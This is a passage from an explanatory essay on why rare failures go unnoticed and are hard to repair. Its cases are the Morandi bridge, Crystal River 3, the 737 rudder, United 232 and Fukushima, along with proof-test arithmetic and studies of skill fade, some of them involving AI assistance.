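The verdict is not final, as Secolo d'Italia's *Ponte Morandi, otto anni dopo Meloni ricorda le 43 vittime* (2026) notes. Castellucci's lawyers have announced an appeal. Prosecutors will probably appeal too, because the court rejected an aggravating charge about workplace safety, according to La Notizia's *Ponte Morandi, dopo otto anni arrivano 32 condanne per un crollo*. The judges were given extra time, until 12 January 2027, to write their reasons, l'Adige's *Ponte Morandi, a gennaio 2027 il deposito delle motivazioni della sentenza* reports. Those reasons should explain why the court thought someone could have found the defect.

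### How much was poor access, and how much neglect?

Poor access certainly contributed. Ivo Vanzi, an engineer on the ministry's commission, testified that people had known about the corrosion for decades but that checks were not simple, according to Espansione TV. A local void is particularly hard to find. Each stay was nearly 90 metres long, so an inspector who opened one metre of casing at random would have had roughly a 1 in 90 chance of finding it. If the steel had been exposed, an inspector would have been far more likely to notice strands that had lost half their thickness.

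But the inspectors had no reason to choose at random. At pier 10, which had the same design, the damage was concentrated near the top of the tower, which is where pier 9 broke. After the verdict, the victims' lawyer, Raffaele Caruso, said that two of the three identical towers had already shown the defect and "no one seriously asked whether the third one had it as well". Vanzi testified that Morandi, the designer, had warned the operator about corrosion as early as 1981, so by then he was less confident in his casing than he had been in 1967.

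The work at pier 11 is the strongest evidence against the defence's argument. The lawyers may be right that maintenance could not have saved pier 9, if "maintenance" means patching concrete and painting what the painters can reach. But engineers at pier 11 had carried the load on new cables, so they no longer needed to know the condition of every old strand. They could have done the same at pier 9 without finding the void. It would have been expensive and disruptive, and they might have spent the money on a sound stay, but they already knew how to do it from their work two towers away.

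The casing allowed corrosion to go so far unseen and made looking for it slow and uncertain. Neglect explains why the operator did so little for 25 years after finding the same problem in the neighbouring towers. Neglect seems the larger cause of the deaths, although the court's reasons or an appeal could change that judgement, especially if they show that the void made pier 9 unlike the others. Poor access and neglect also reinforce each other. When an inspection is difficult and likely to be inconclusive, a manager can easily justify spending this year's budget on something else.

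### Crystal River 3

The tendons in Genoa were hard to inspect. At Crystal River 3, on Florida's Gulf coast, inspectors could test the tendons, but the wall that contained them had no opening large enough for the plant's biggest replaceable parts to pass through.

The plant began commercial operation in 1977. Its reactor heated water under high pressure, and two steam generators used that heat to turn a separate supply of water into steam for the turbine. Each generator was a steel vessel more than 20 metres tall that weighed about 500 tons and contained thousands of thin tubes. Both stood inside the containment building, a steel-lined concrete cylinder with walls 42 inches (just over a metre) thick. The building was meant to hold in radioactive material after an accident.

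Manufacturers of that period generally designed steam generators to last for a plant's full 40-year licence. It therefore made sense to build the containment wall without a permanent door for them, since any opening is a place where the wall could leak or crack.

The expectation was wrong for much of the industry. Tubes corroded and cracked early, and the Surry plant in Virginia began replacing generators in 1979, after less than ten years of operation. Those at Crystal River lasted 32 years. Its owner, Progress Energy, replaced them in 2009 because it wanted to increase the plant's power and run it for another 20 years after its licence expired in 2016. Even a part that lasts almost its full design life can need replacing if the owner decides to run the machine for longer than planned.

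The building's equipment hatch was too small, so the engineers decided to cut a hole about 25 feet by 27 feet through the wall. Steel tendons ran through the wall vertically and horizontally, and the engineers had to release the ones that crossed the planned opening before cutting. Workers then removed the concrete with jets of high-pressure water. In October 2009 they found a crack inside the wall, parallel to the outer surface and about 10 inches from it. A large sheet of concrete had separated from the rest, a failure that engineers call delamination.

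The horizontal tendons curved around the building inside its wall and pressed the concrete on their inner side towards the centre. No tendons held in the layer of concrete outside them. That layer was also compressed along its curve, which made it tend to bow outwards, as a playing card does when its ends are pushed together. Very little steel ran through the wall from front to back, so only the strength of the concrete held the outer layer to the rest. The ducts weakened this bond by taking up part of the surface where the layers joined. When workers released some tendons and left their neighbours tight, they changed the forces on this weak surface, and it tore.

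Crews finished installing the new generators and started to repair the wall. They released more tendons, removed the loose concrete, poured new concrete and began to tighten the tendons again. In March 2011, with the retightening well advanced, another section of wall separated.

Progress Energy estimated that year that a further repair would cost between $900 million and $1.3 billion. Duke Energy, which took over the company in 2012, commissioned an independent review that put the cost at about $1.5 billion, or $3.4 billion and eight years in the worst case. Duke announced in February 2013 that it would close the plant. Insurers paid $835 million. In 2016 a Duke subsidiary issued about $1.3 billion of bonds to recover the money still invested in the plant, and its Florida customers are repaying the bonds through their electricity bills.

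### Was the wall impossible to cut, or did they cut it badly?

Progress Energy hired a consulting firm, Performance Improvement International, to investigate the first separation. The firm blamed a combination of causes, including high stress in the tendons, weak concrete and aggregate, the removal of the concrete, and how many tendons workers had released and in what order. It also found that the industry's standard calculations didn't adequately account for the concentration of stress around the ducts. Progress Energy argued that nobody could reasonably have predicted the crack.

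Critics blamed Progress Energy's management. Contractors with long experience of replacing steam generators had managed the earlier projects in the United States, but the company managed its own, reportedly to save about $15 million. That saving was worthwhile only if managing the job internally raised the chance of a $1.5 billion loss by less than one percentage point. The company also had reason for caution, because in 1976, before the plant opened, a layer of concrete had separated from the containment's dome, and the builders had to replace it and anchor the new layer with steel.

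Several other plants had cut through post-tensioned containments and returned to service, including Oconee in South Carolina and Arkansas Nuclear One. Three Mile Island's Unit 1, whose reactor and steam generators came from the same manufacturer as Crystal River's, did so during the same winter that Crystal River's wall cracked. These successes show that cutting such a wall need not destroy it, but they don't prove that Progress Energy was careless, because a wall with weaker concrete may fail under a procedure that is safe elsewhere. The consultants' finding about the release of the tendons is consistent with either carelessness or weaker concrete, since engineers chose how to release them using calculations they thought were adequate. Florida's regulators never ruled on whether the company had acted prudently, because it reached settlements with customers' representatives.

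The second separation is harder to excuse because by 2011 everyone involved knew that this wall could split when the tension in its tendons changed. But knowing this did not give them a safe way to finish, because the building could not function with slack tendons.

Lack of access alone usually means a longer shutdown and the expense of cutting a hole. At Crystal River, it also meant that each time someone changed the forces in the wall, there was a small chance of ruining a sound building. Estimates of what a repair costs without access should include that risk. If one job in 50 destroys a plant worth $2 billion, the average cost per job rises by $40 million, even though the other 49 owners will report that the work went well.

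### What changed after Ynys-y-Gwas

Crystal River's tendons were easier to inspect than Morandi's because they lay in grease instead of mortar. Inspectors could measure their tension and take out sample wires. Most bridge builders had chosen mortar because it bonds the steel to the concrete and protects the steel well when it fills the duct. Britain learned the danger of incompletely filled ducts from a much smaller bridge than the one in Genoa.

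Ynys-y-Gwas was a single-span road bridge in South Wales, built in 1953 from short concrete blocks held together by steel tendons. It had shown no obvious sign of distress before it collapsed in December 1985, with nobody on it. Investigators found that water carrying road salt had corroded the tendons at the thin mortar joints between the blocks.

The British government stopped commissioning new bridges with mortar-filled tendons in 1992. In 1996 it lifted the ban for bridges cast in one piece on site, but kept it for those assembled from blocks, where any joint could leak. By then engineers had written stricter rules for the mortar and the ducts. Builders had to use sealed plastic ducts, test them for leaks, and practise filling them on a trial section first. Under those rules, a trial in 1967 would probably have shown at once that Morandi's ducts were too tight.

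Highway authorities also ordered special inspections of existing bridges. Inspectors drilled into selected ducts, looked inside with a small camera and tested the mortar for salt. A careless operator can damage a tendon while drilling, and a badly sealed hole lets in water. Each hole reveals only the few centimetres around it, so inspectors have to choose the places where problems are most likely, such as joints, anchorages and high points where air collects.

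For new bridges, many designers moved the tendons out of the concrete. In a bridge with a hollow deck, they can run the tendons through the open space inside, where inspectors can walk beside them. A 1994 British standard required designers to ensure that external tendons could be inspected and replaced. But external tendons usually need more steel to do the same work, are more exposed to fire and vandalism, and can still corrode. In 2000, seven years after the Mid-Bay Bridge in Florida opened, inspectors found that some of its external tendons had failed. Because the tendons were outside the concrete, crews could examine the rest and replace the 11 that needed it.

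Swiss engineers found a way to check tendons that stay inside the concrete. They enclose each tendon in a plastic duct and insulate its anchorages, so that no current can pass between the tendon and the ordinary reinforcement. If the electrical resistance between them later drops, the plastic probably has a leak, and water may be able to reach the steel. The test can reveal a fault in the protection before the tendon has corroded, but it works only if builders install the insulation from the start.

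Engineers can fit older bridges with sensors that pick up the sound of a wire snapping. The sensors can't detect breaks that happened before installation, so engineers still need to open the structure to learn how much steel is left. Transport for London used both methods on the Hammersmith Flyover, a 1961 bridge assembled from concrete blocks. The agency closed the flyover in December 2011, after the sensors detected breaking wires and inspectors found serious corrosion. It reopened the flyover to light vehicles within weeks, and engineers later added new tendons to take over from the old ones.

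## Why can a rare failure go unnoticed and resist diagnosis?

A bridge stay carries load every day, so severe corrosion will eventually become apparent, though perhaps only when the bridge collapses. An emergency generator is idle on most days, and nobody can tell by looking at an idle generator whether it works.

Such a failure stays hidden until someone needs the generator. The usual account of hidden failures goes back to *Reliability-Centered Maintenance* (1978), which Stanley Nowlan and Howard Heap of United Airlines wrote for the US Department of Defense. To plan maintenance, they first ask whether the crew would notice a part's failure during normal duties. If the crew wouldn't, and no other maintenance reliably prevents the failure, mechanics have to check for it on a schedule. A hidden failure removes a protection, so it usually does no harm until something else fails too.

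Suppose a hospital installs a generator that should start by itself when the mains fail. In the third year, the battery that turns the starter motor dies. The mains keep the lights on, so nobody tries to start the generator. A green lamp on the control panel stays lit because it shows only that the switch is set to "automatic". In the eleventh year, a storm brings down the power line, and the engine doesn't turn because the battery has been dead for eight years. Until that night, the generator's log contained no failures, so anyone who estimated its failure rate from the log would have put it at zero.

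### The arithmetic of proof tests

The hospital could have found the dead battery with a proof test, in this case a trial start of the generator. Let λ be the rate of hidden failures and τ the time between tests. Assume that each test finds every fault and that staff repair the fault at once. At a time t after a test, the chance that the generator is dead is

1 − e^(−λt) ≈ λt,

provided that λt is small. This chance climbs steadily from zero just after one test to λτ just before the next, so its average is half the final value:

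average probability of failure on demand ≈ λτ/2.

Lundteigen and Rausand add in *Calculation of PFD using RBD* that the same number can be read as the average share of the test interval during which the equipment is down.

If the generator suffers a hidden failure once in a million hours on average, or about once in 114 years, the probability that it is dead at any given time averages about 0.4% with yearly tests and about 4.4% with tests every ten years. If nobody ever tests it, the chance that it is dead after 30 years is about 23%.

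The formula also shows one way that rarity can lengthen a repair, if the repair is timed from the moment of failure. A hidden failure goes undetected for τ/2 on average. Suppose the hospital will accept a 0.44% chance that the generator won't start. With the failure rate above, it must test every year, and a failure goes undetected for about six months on average. If the hospital buys a generator that fails a tenth as often, it can meet the same target by testing every ten years, but a failure then goes undetected for about five years on average. The hospital is no worse protected on average, because it has a tenth as many failures, though each lasts about ten times as long.

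Testing more often would shorten the wait, but every test takes staff time and may leave the hospital unprotected during the test. If each test takes the generator out of service for eight hours, testing adds 8/τ to the average share of time lost.

| Time between tests | Lost to hidden failures | Lost to testing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.04% | 1.10% | 1.1% |
| 5.5 months | 0.20% | 0.20% | 0.4% |
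| 1 year | 0.44% | 0.09% | 0.5% |
| 10 years | 4.4% | 0.01% | 4.4% |

Monthly tests would leave the hospital less protected than yearly ones. If each test takes d hours and the generator's failure rate is λ per hour, the best interval between tests is √(2d/λ) hours, so a generator that fails a hundredth as often needs testing a tenth as often. Even a well-planned schedule therefore leaves rarer failures hidden for longer.

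Tests can also damage equipment. Diesel engines wear faster when operators start them cold and run them straight to full load. In the 1980s, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission encouraged power plants to cut back on such tests of their emergency generators. Technicians may also leave something disconnected after a test. If one test in 1,000 leaves the generator unable to run until the next test, that adds 0.1 percentage points to the average chance that it is out of service, and testing more often doesn't reduce this addition.

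The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air accidents, describes a likely example in *Uncontrolled Descent and Collision With Terrain* (1999). During a ground check in Seattle that February, a United Airlines crew found that one rudder pedal of their Boeing 737 needed more force than usual. Early findings pointed to a misplaced spring guide in the valve that controls the rudder. Mechanics had tested the valve for cracks 71 flight hours before. They had done the crack test twice, but only after the first had they done the full acceptance test, which would have caught the mistake.

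Operators can find some hidden faults without a full test by testing only part of a function. For example, they can move a pipeline's emergency valve a short way to check that it isn't stuck, without stopping the flow. Jin and Rausand (2014), in *Reliability of safety-instrumented systems subject to partial testing and common-cause failures*, developed formulas for combining partial and full tests. If monthly partial tests reveal 60% of the faults and yearly full tests reveal the rest, an average probability of 0.44% that the valve fails when needed falls to about 0.2%. Operators still need the full test to check whether the valve can close tightly.

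### How spares hide failures

Adding a spare can hide a failure that would otherwise be obvious. When a building's only water pump stops, the taps run dry. If the building has two pumps running and either can supply it alone, one can stop without anyone noticing. The building then depends on a single pump, while its owner believes both are working.

Suppose the hospital buys a second generator and tests both on the same day each year. If they fail independently, the chance that both are dead at time t is (λt)². The average over the interval is

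(λτ)²/3,

or about 0.003%. This is a third higher than the square of the single-generator average, because both generators are most likely to be dead towards the end of the interval. The 61508 Association's *Effects of Proof Testing* (2023) treats tests done together separately from staggered ones. If the hospital tests the generators six months apart, the average falls to 5(λτ)²/24, or about 0.002%.

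But generators in the same basement can flood together. In *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, Rausand and Lundteigen distinguish sudden shocks, which disable several items at once, from stresses such as heat or vibration, which disable them over time. If 5% of each generator's failures come from a shock that disables both, these failures add 0.05 × λτ/2, or about 0.02% with yearly tests.

| Average chance that no generator works | Yearly tests | Tests every ten years |
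|---|---|---|
| One generator | 0.44% | 4.4% |
| Two, failing independently | 0.003% | 0.26% |
| Two, with 5% of failures shared | 0.024% | 0.45% |

With yearly tests, the second generator cuts the risk about 18-fold, while an engineer who assumed the generators fail independently would have expected about 170-fold. A third generator in the same basement would hardly help, because a flood would disable it too. The 5% is only an illustration, and the right figure depends on the equipment. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015), from a project for the petroleum industry, gives such shares and checklists for particular types of equipment, both derived from operating experience.

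### Spares as proof

John Downer, who studies how regulators assess technology, argues that engineers use redundancy partly to prove reliability by calculation. Littlewood and Strigini showed that nobody can test a part for long enough to demonstrate a rate of one failure in a billion hours. But an engineer who has shown that each of two redundant parts has a one-in-10,000 chance of failing can multiply the figures and claim a one-in-100-million chance that both fail, without another test. The multiplication is valid only if the parts fail independently, and Butler and Finelli pointed out that even a century of testing might not establish whether they do.

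In *When Failure is an Option*, Downer (2009) suspects that the demand for numerical proof can push designers to add spares even where they increase the danger. He imagines an aircraft that can fly on one engine. Each engine has a one-in-ten chance of failing during a flight, and one failed engine in ten explodes and destroys the aircraft. The chance of losing the aircraft is about 2.8% with two engines and about 3.9% with four, because the extra engines add more risk of an explosion than they remove from the risk of losing all power. These numbers are unrealistically high, but Boeing used the same reasoning to argue that its 777 was safer with two engines than with four. In 1989, an exploding engine on a DC-10 cut all three of the aircraft's hydraulic systems.

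Engineers mainly address this by monitoring each spare and keeping the spares separate. If an alarm reports a dead generator at once and staff repair it within 24 hours, the average chance of finding it dead falls from 0.44% to 0.0024%, about the same improvement as adding a second, fully independent generator. But an alarm responds only to what its sensor measures, and a battery with normal voltage can still be too weak to turn an engine.

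Separation can mean distance, walls, different designs or different people. Downer describes a Lockheed L-1011 on which the same maintenance staff had checked all three engines and left the oil seals out of each one. Airlines that fly twin-engined aircraft far out over oceans must now have different people do the same job on each engine. But no rule can list everything that two spares might share. American and European regulators had identically worded rules on separating the Boeing 747-400's spare wiring, yet the Europeans read them more strictly and made Boeing redesign the wiring.

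Downer accepts that spares and varied designs make systems safer. He also accepts that airliners generally prove as safe as regulators predict, though he mainly credits the long service records of similar earlier aircraft. He criticizes the calculated number more than the decision to fit a spare. In the hospital example, assuming that the generators fail independently understates the risk about ninefold, but the second generator is still well worth having.

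### The Boeing 737 rudder

Even after a rare failure causes visible harm, it may be hard to diagnose because investigators have few earlier cases to compare it with and good reason to suspect more common causes first. If pilots' mistakes cause a certain kind of crash 100 times as often as a jammed valve does, the evidence must favour the valve by more than 100 to 1 before the valve becomes the more likely explanation.

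On 3 March 1991, United Airlines Flight 585, a Boeing 737, rolled to the right while approaching Colorado Springs and hit the ground, killing all 25 people on board. Pilots had reported unexpected rudder movements twice in the previous week, and mechanics had replaced parts each time. The flight recorder stored only five kinds of data, which did not include the rudder's position. Investigators could not run the unit that moved the rudder because fire had damaged it too badly.

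The investigators also considered a rotor, a rolling mass of air that can form downwind of mountains. In their simulations, a rotor had to turn at about 0.6 radians per second to make a 737 extremely hard to control, but a typical one that day would have turned at about 0.06 radians per second. In December 1992 the NTSB reported that it could not identify the cause.

USAir Flight 427, another 737, crashed near Pittsburgh on 8 September 1994, killing all 132 people on board. It had just flown through the turbulent wake of another airliner. Flight 427's data recorder stored 11 kinds of data, but again not the rudder's position. The NTSB held two public hearings and examined hardware from dozens of aircraft.

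Suspicion centred on a valve with two metal slides, one inside the other. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Boeing Model 737-3B7* explains that pressing a pedal moves the inner slide, which lets hydraulic fluid push the rudder. The outer slide also moves when the pilot wants the rudder to move fast. If one slide jammed, the other was supposed to counteract it. But pilots had no reliable way to tell that a slide had jammed, and mechanics serviced the unit only when something seemed wrong, so a jam could go unnoticed until a pilot next pushed a pedal hard.

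Investigators inspected the valve from Flight 427 at up to 130 times magnification and found no sign of a jam. They tried dirty fluid, air bubbles and sudden loads like those from a wake, and the unit kept working. In separate tests, they inserted metal chips into other valve parts. The slides cut through almost all of the chips, and the one chip that caused a jam left a mark.

In August 1996 investigators chilled the unit to −40°C and injected hydraulic fluid at 77°C. The control arm stuck for about five seconds. When they later took the valve apart, they again found no marks, and the unit passed the manufacturer's acceptance test. The valve could therefore jam without leaving a trace, so the lack of marks did not rule out a jam. In 1984 another operator had removed a unit after the rudder swung fully over in flight. Testers found no fault, mechanics fitted the unit to a second aircraft,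 and it failed again. The NTSB first learned of this from the manufacturer in January 1999.

Boeing's engineers made the most important discovery in data from that October's repeat of the cold test. If the outer slide was jammed off centre and someone pushed a pedal hard, the linkages bent and the inner slide travelled too far. Fluid then flowed the wrong way, the rudder moved opposite to the pilot's command, and pushing harder kept it there. A new unit stalled or reversed only if the outer slide jammed at least 38% of the way along its travel in one direction, but 12% was enough in the unit from Flight 427.

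By then the investigators also had a crew's account. On 9 June 1996, Eastwind Airlines Flight 517, also a 737, had rolled suddenly near Richmond, Virginia. The captain said he had pressed hard on the left pedal, which felt stiff, while the aircraft still tended to roll right. He was flying fast enough for the wing controls to overcome the rudder, and he landed safely.

Investigators could not determine the cause from computer simulations alone, because both a reversed rudder and a pilot's mistake could reproduce the recorded flights. But for Boeing's explanation of the Eastwind flight to be right, the captain must have pressed the right pedal lightly but later remembered standing on the left one. He must also have reacted faster than he did in a later test flight, when he knew what was coming. In March 1999, eight years after the first crash, the NTSB concluded that reversed rudders had most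 likely caused all three events.

Boeing disagreed. Its tightest-fitting valve had jammed only when the fluid was about 80°C hotter than the valve housing, and in normal test flights the two differed by less than 10°C. The FAA said it could not rule out the NTSB's explanation but saw no conclusive evidence for it. The NTSB could not explain how the slide would jam in ordinary flight without leaving a mark. Its explanation is best supported for Eastwind, where the pilots survived and could describe how the pedals behaved. The support is weaker for the two crashes because it comes partly from their resemblance to Eastwind.

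The tests established that the valve could reverse the rudder, which was reason enough to redesign it. By 1999 the world's 737s had flown more than 92 million hours, so even if all three events were reversals, that was only about one per 30 million hours. Poor records made this rare fault much harder to find. If the recorders had stored the positions of the pedals and the rudder, investigators could have seen directly whether they matched. The NTSB had called for more detailed recorders in February 1995.

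On 23 February 1999, the rudder of a MetroJet 737 fitted with the redesigned valve moved slowly to its limit in flight. The crew followed the airline's written procedure for a jammed rudder, switched to the standby system and landed safely in Baltimore. Investigators had found no jam by the time the NTSB finished its report a month later.

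## Why are people unprepared to repair what rarely fails?

The MetroJet crew had a written procedure to follow, which airlines had adopted after the earlier 737 accidents. The crew of Flight 585 had no such procedure in 1991.

People may be unprepared to repair what rarely fails because repair takes skill, and skill fades without practice. People get practice from real failures or from drills. A part that everyone thinks is infallible seldom fails, and nobody pays for drills on it, so the people who may have to repair it get little or no practice.

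Suppose a plant runs 20 pumps that each fail once in 100,000 hours, and five technicians share the repairs. The plant has about 1.75 failures a year, so each technician repairs a pump about once every three years. If the owner buys pumps that fail a tenth as often, each technician repairs one about once every 29 years, and about a third of them will repair none in a 30-year career.

The owner could instead call in a specialist team. Five people serving 100 plants with the better pumps would handle about 18 failures a year between them, enough to stay in practice. Rarity therefore matters most when there are too few machines for anyone to specialise in them, or when the repair can't wait for a specialist, as is usually the case for pilots and reactor operators.

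### Bainbridge's irony

*Ironies of Automation*, by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), is the best-known account of this problem as it affects people who supervise automatic machinery. It mainly covers process industries such as chemicals, where designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator with the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate. Those tasks often include taking over when something goes wrong.

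An operator who runs a plant by hand every day makes a few well-timed adjustments. After years of only watching, the same person may overcorrect and make the process swing above and below its target. The operator is also likely to take over when the process is already going wrong and needs unusual actions, so the job requires more skill than usual after the operator's skill has declined.

Rare failures are also harder to diagnose, because people recall knowledge less easily when they seldom use it, and they forget much of what they learn in a classroom without practice. Diagnosing a failure also requires knowing what the plant has been doing recently. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but someone who has to respond quickly to an alarm can't do that. Watching the displays is a poor substitute, because even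 a highly motivated person can't pay close attention for more than about half an hour to a screen on which almost nothing happens.

She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human help, may need the greatest spending on operator training. She also reported a concern that the first automated plants were relying on former manual operators, whose successors would never have learned the skills. At one plant she knew of, managers had to be there on the night shift or the operators would switch the process to manual control.

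Bainbridge's five-page paper argues from other people's experiments, and it is more about controlling a process than repairing a machine. A mechanic with a broken pump usually has more time than an operator with a runaway reaction, but both have to work out what is wrong. Later experiments suggest that this diagnostic ability is the more vulnerable one.

### Which skills fade?

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. They varied how much automation the pilots used, graded their flying and asked them what they were thinking about. Even pilots who said they rarely flew by hand could read the instruments and control the aircraft fairly well. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding which navigation step came next and recognising instrument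 failures. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these mental tasks.

These results partly contradict Bainbridge, who expected the fine timing of manual control to suffer most among the physical skills, but they support her concern about diagnosis. The sample of 16 pilots is small. The experimenters also had no scores from before the pilots started using automation, so some of the weak skills may never have been strong.

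Colonoscopy offers evidence from real patients. Doctors called endoscopists examine the bowel with a camera and look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Some now use AI software that marks suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied what happened to doctors' own detection rates at four Polish centres after this software arrived. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, the researchers compared procedures done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. Across 1,443 procedures by 19 experienced endoscopists, the share that found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

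The researchers in the earlier study didn't assign anyone at random, and a change in the patients or the season might explain some of the fall. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) then found no such decline in a Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. They followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 procedures, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and counted the procedures in which the endoscopist found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

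| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group was reliably better or worse afterwards than before, but the trial could have missed a moderate loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the 95% confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. Some of the less experienced doctors did fewer than 30 procedures in the last phase, and the whole group had gained more than a year's practice by then, which could have hidden a loss.

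The two studies also looked at doctors in different situations. The Polish doctors were still using AI for their other patients, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once doctors stop using AI. That would be good news for a hospital that gives up its software, but little help in an emergency, when someone has to get it right at the first attempt.

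People can also fail to learn a repair skill in the first place, which is called "never-skilling" to distinguish it from an expert's loss of skill (The Next Web, *Never-skilling*). In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 people who regularly programmed in Python but had never used Trio, a library for making a program do several things at once. Each had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. Half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution, and the others had only the instructions and web search. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

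The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the others 67%, according to Anthropic, the AI company whose fellowship programme supported the work. The paper reports a slightly smaller gap of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The AI group did not finish significantly faster. The gap was widest on questions about debugging, which is finding and explaining errors in code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the people without AI made more mistakes and had to fix them. Those without AI typically ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one in the AI group.

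The comparison of question types was exploratory, so the debugging result needs to be replicated. The experiment took about an hour, and the participants had no reason to remember Trio afterwards. In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, the software engineer Goedecke objects to readers who treat the paper as proof that AI makes people slower and dumber. The details support him, at least on speed. Some participants spent up to 11 minutes composing questions for the assistant, and others retyped its code by hand, while those who pasted the code finished fastest.

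Together these experiments support a modest version of Bainbridge's argument. People who don't deal with faults are worse at diagnosing them, at least in the short term, but well-learned manual skills can last for years. None of the studies followed people who had waited decades for a single failure, so the evidence for those cases comes from accidents.

### United Airlines Flight 232

On 19 July 1989, a fan disk burst in the tail engine of United Airlines Flight 232, a DC-10 flying from Denver to Chicago. The explosion disabled all the plane's hydraulics. The pilots could no longer move any control surface on the wings or tail, and they had no manual backup.

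The Los Angeles Times' *Fear of Flying* quoted a safety expert, John Gallipault, who said design engineers expected a triple hydraulic failure about once in 300 years. The manufacturer, the FAA and United all considered it too unlikely to need a procedure, according to the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report, United Airlines Flight 232* (1990). They relied on the three systems being independent, although all three had lines near the tail engine. They also had a recent warning from another type of aircraft, a Japan Airlines 747 that lost all four of its hydraulic systems in 1985 when a bulkhead near the tail burst. The crash killed 520 of the 524 people on board.

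Captain Al Haynes and his crew found they could steer by running one wing engine harder than the other. Adding power to both engines raised the nose and reducing power lowered it, but only after a delay. Dennis Fitch, a United flight instructor travelling as a passenger, worked the throttles while the others handled the radio, the checklists and the landing gear. The aircraft kept pulling to the right, and its nose rose and fell in slow cycles. After 44 minutes they reached the runway at Sioux City, Iowa, flying much too fast and descending much too steeply. The aircraft broke up, and 111 of the 296 people on board died, according to the NTSB's *United Airlines Flight 232 McDonnell Douglas DC-10-10*.

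Fitch had reportedly tried steering with the throttles in a simulator after the Japanese crash. If so, one of the four pilots had chosen to practise for a failure that was considered impossible. Albright, a pilot who writes about accidents, also credits United's decade of training in crew resource management, which teaches crews to share work and question one another. That training was useful because it did not require anyone to predict the failure.

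More specific training might not have saved more lives. The investigators asked experienced DC-10 pilots to fly the damaged aircraft in a simulator. The pilots could keep it in the air but couldn't reliably bring it down at a chosen place and speed, and the NTSB concluded that airlines could not teach crews to land it safely. Landing without hydraulics is still possible with skill and luck. In 2003 a missile cut all the hydraulics of a DHL cargo aircraft leaving Baghdad, and its crew of three landed it using engine power alone.

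After Sioux City, the manufacturer and the FAA added a valve to the DC-10 that shuts off part of one hydraulic system if it starts to leak at the tail, which preserves enough fluid for the pilots to keep some control. NASA engineers wrote software that steers a plane with its engines. Test pilots used it to land an F-15 fighter in 1993 and an MD-11 airliner in 1995, but airlines have not adopted the software.

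The NTSB blamed the crash on the inspectors at United's engine workshop, who had missed a crack in the disk. Albright argues instead that the original mistake was certifying an aircraft in which one engine failure could disable all the controls. On either account, there was no procedure because people trusted the design, and the lack of one was probably a minor cause of the deaths.

### The isolation condenser at Fukushima

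Lack of practice probably did more harm at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan in March 2011. Unit 1, the oldest reactor there, had two isolation condensers, which are tanks of water that can cool a reactor without pumps. Steam from the reactor condenses in tubes inside each tank, and the condensed water runs back to the reactor by gravity. The water in the tank boils off through two vents in the building's wall, which the staff called the pig's snout.

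*Accident response at TEPCO's Fukushima Dai-ichi NPS*, a chapter of the Japanese government inquiry's interim report, reconstructs what the operators did. An earthquake struck at 14:46 on 11 March, and the reactor shut down. Six minutes later, both condensers started automatically. The operators stopped them after 11 minutes, then used one to control the reactor's pressure by opening and closing a valve.

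At about 15:37 the tsunami knocked out the power, and the lamps that showed the position of each valve went dark. The operators couldn't remember whether they had last left the valve open or closed. They also didn't realise that the power loss had triggered a safety circuit, which was designed to close the condenser's valves if a pipe broke or if the circuit lost power. The condenser had almost certainly stopped cooling the reactor, but for more than two hours nobody on the shift or at the emergency headquarters thought of this.

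According to *Accident response at TEPCO's Fukushima Dai-ichi NPS*, nobody on the Unit 1 shift had operated the condenser before that day. Some had heard from older colleagues that a working condenser blows steam out of the wall with a roar and a bluish flash. Yet nobody thought to look or listen for these signs until 18:18, when a few lamps came back on and showed that two of the valves were closed.

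The operators opened the valves and went outside to look for steam, but the building blocked their view of the vents. They saw a little steam above the roof, and then none. Fearing that the tank was running dry, they shut the condenser down again at 18:25. The tank had plenty of water, and its gauge still read about 65% seven months later. By 21:30 the operators had checked the procedures, learned that the condenser could run for hours without a refill, and opened the valve again.

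The inquiry did not think these last moves made much difference. The condenser also had valves inside the reactor's containment vessel. These valves had probably almost closed when the power failed, and nobody could move them from the control room. The mistaken belief that the condenser was working did more damage. Managers at the emergency headquarters still believed this late that evening because they didn't know the operators had shut the condenser down. They worried more about Unit 2 and made no preparations that day to pump water into Unit 1 with fire engines.

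Between 16:42 and 16:56 the water level in the reactor fell by 60 cm, and engineers calculated that the fuel would be exposed within about an hour, but no one at headquarters connected the falling water level with the condenser. At 17:50 the operators found high radiation at the reactor building, which suggests that some of the fuel was already uncovered. A team that recognised immediately that the condenser had failed would therefore have had about two hours to find another source of water, in the dark, after an earthquake and a tsunami. Experience would have improved their chances but might not have saved the reactor.

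### What drills can and can't do

Bainbridge proposed letting operators run the process by hand for a short part of each shift, or giving them a simulator where that was impractical. A crude simulator can teach operators how a process behaves, but they can learn fast, accurate reactions only on a realistic one.

Drills clearly improve people's response to the emergency they rehearse. In an earlier experiment, *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013), Casner and two colleagues tested 18 airline pilots, again in a 747 simulator, on emergencies they had practised. The pilots handled an emergency well when it came in the form they knew from training, but when it came unexpectedly, their responses were slower and varied much more from one pilot to another. Trainers who want the skill to transfer therefore have to vary the drill and sometimes keep its timing secret.

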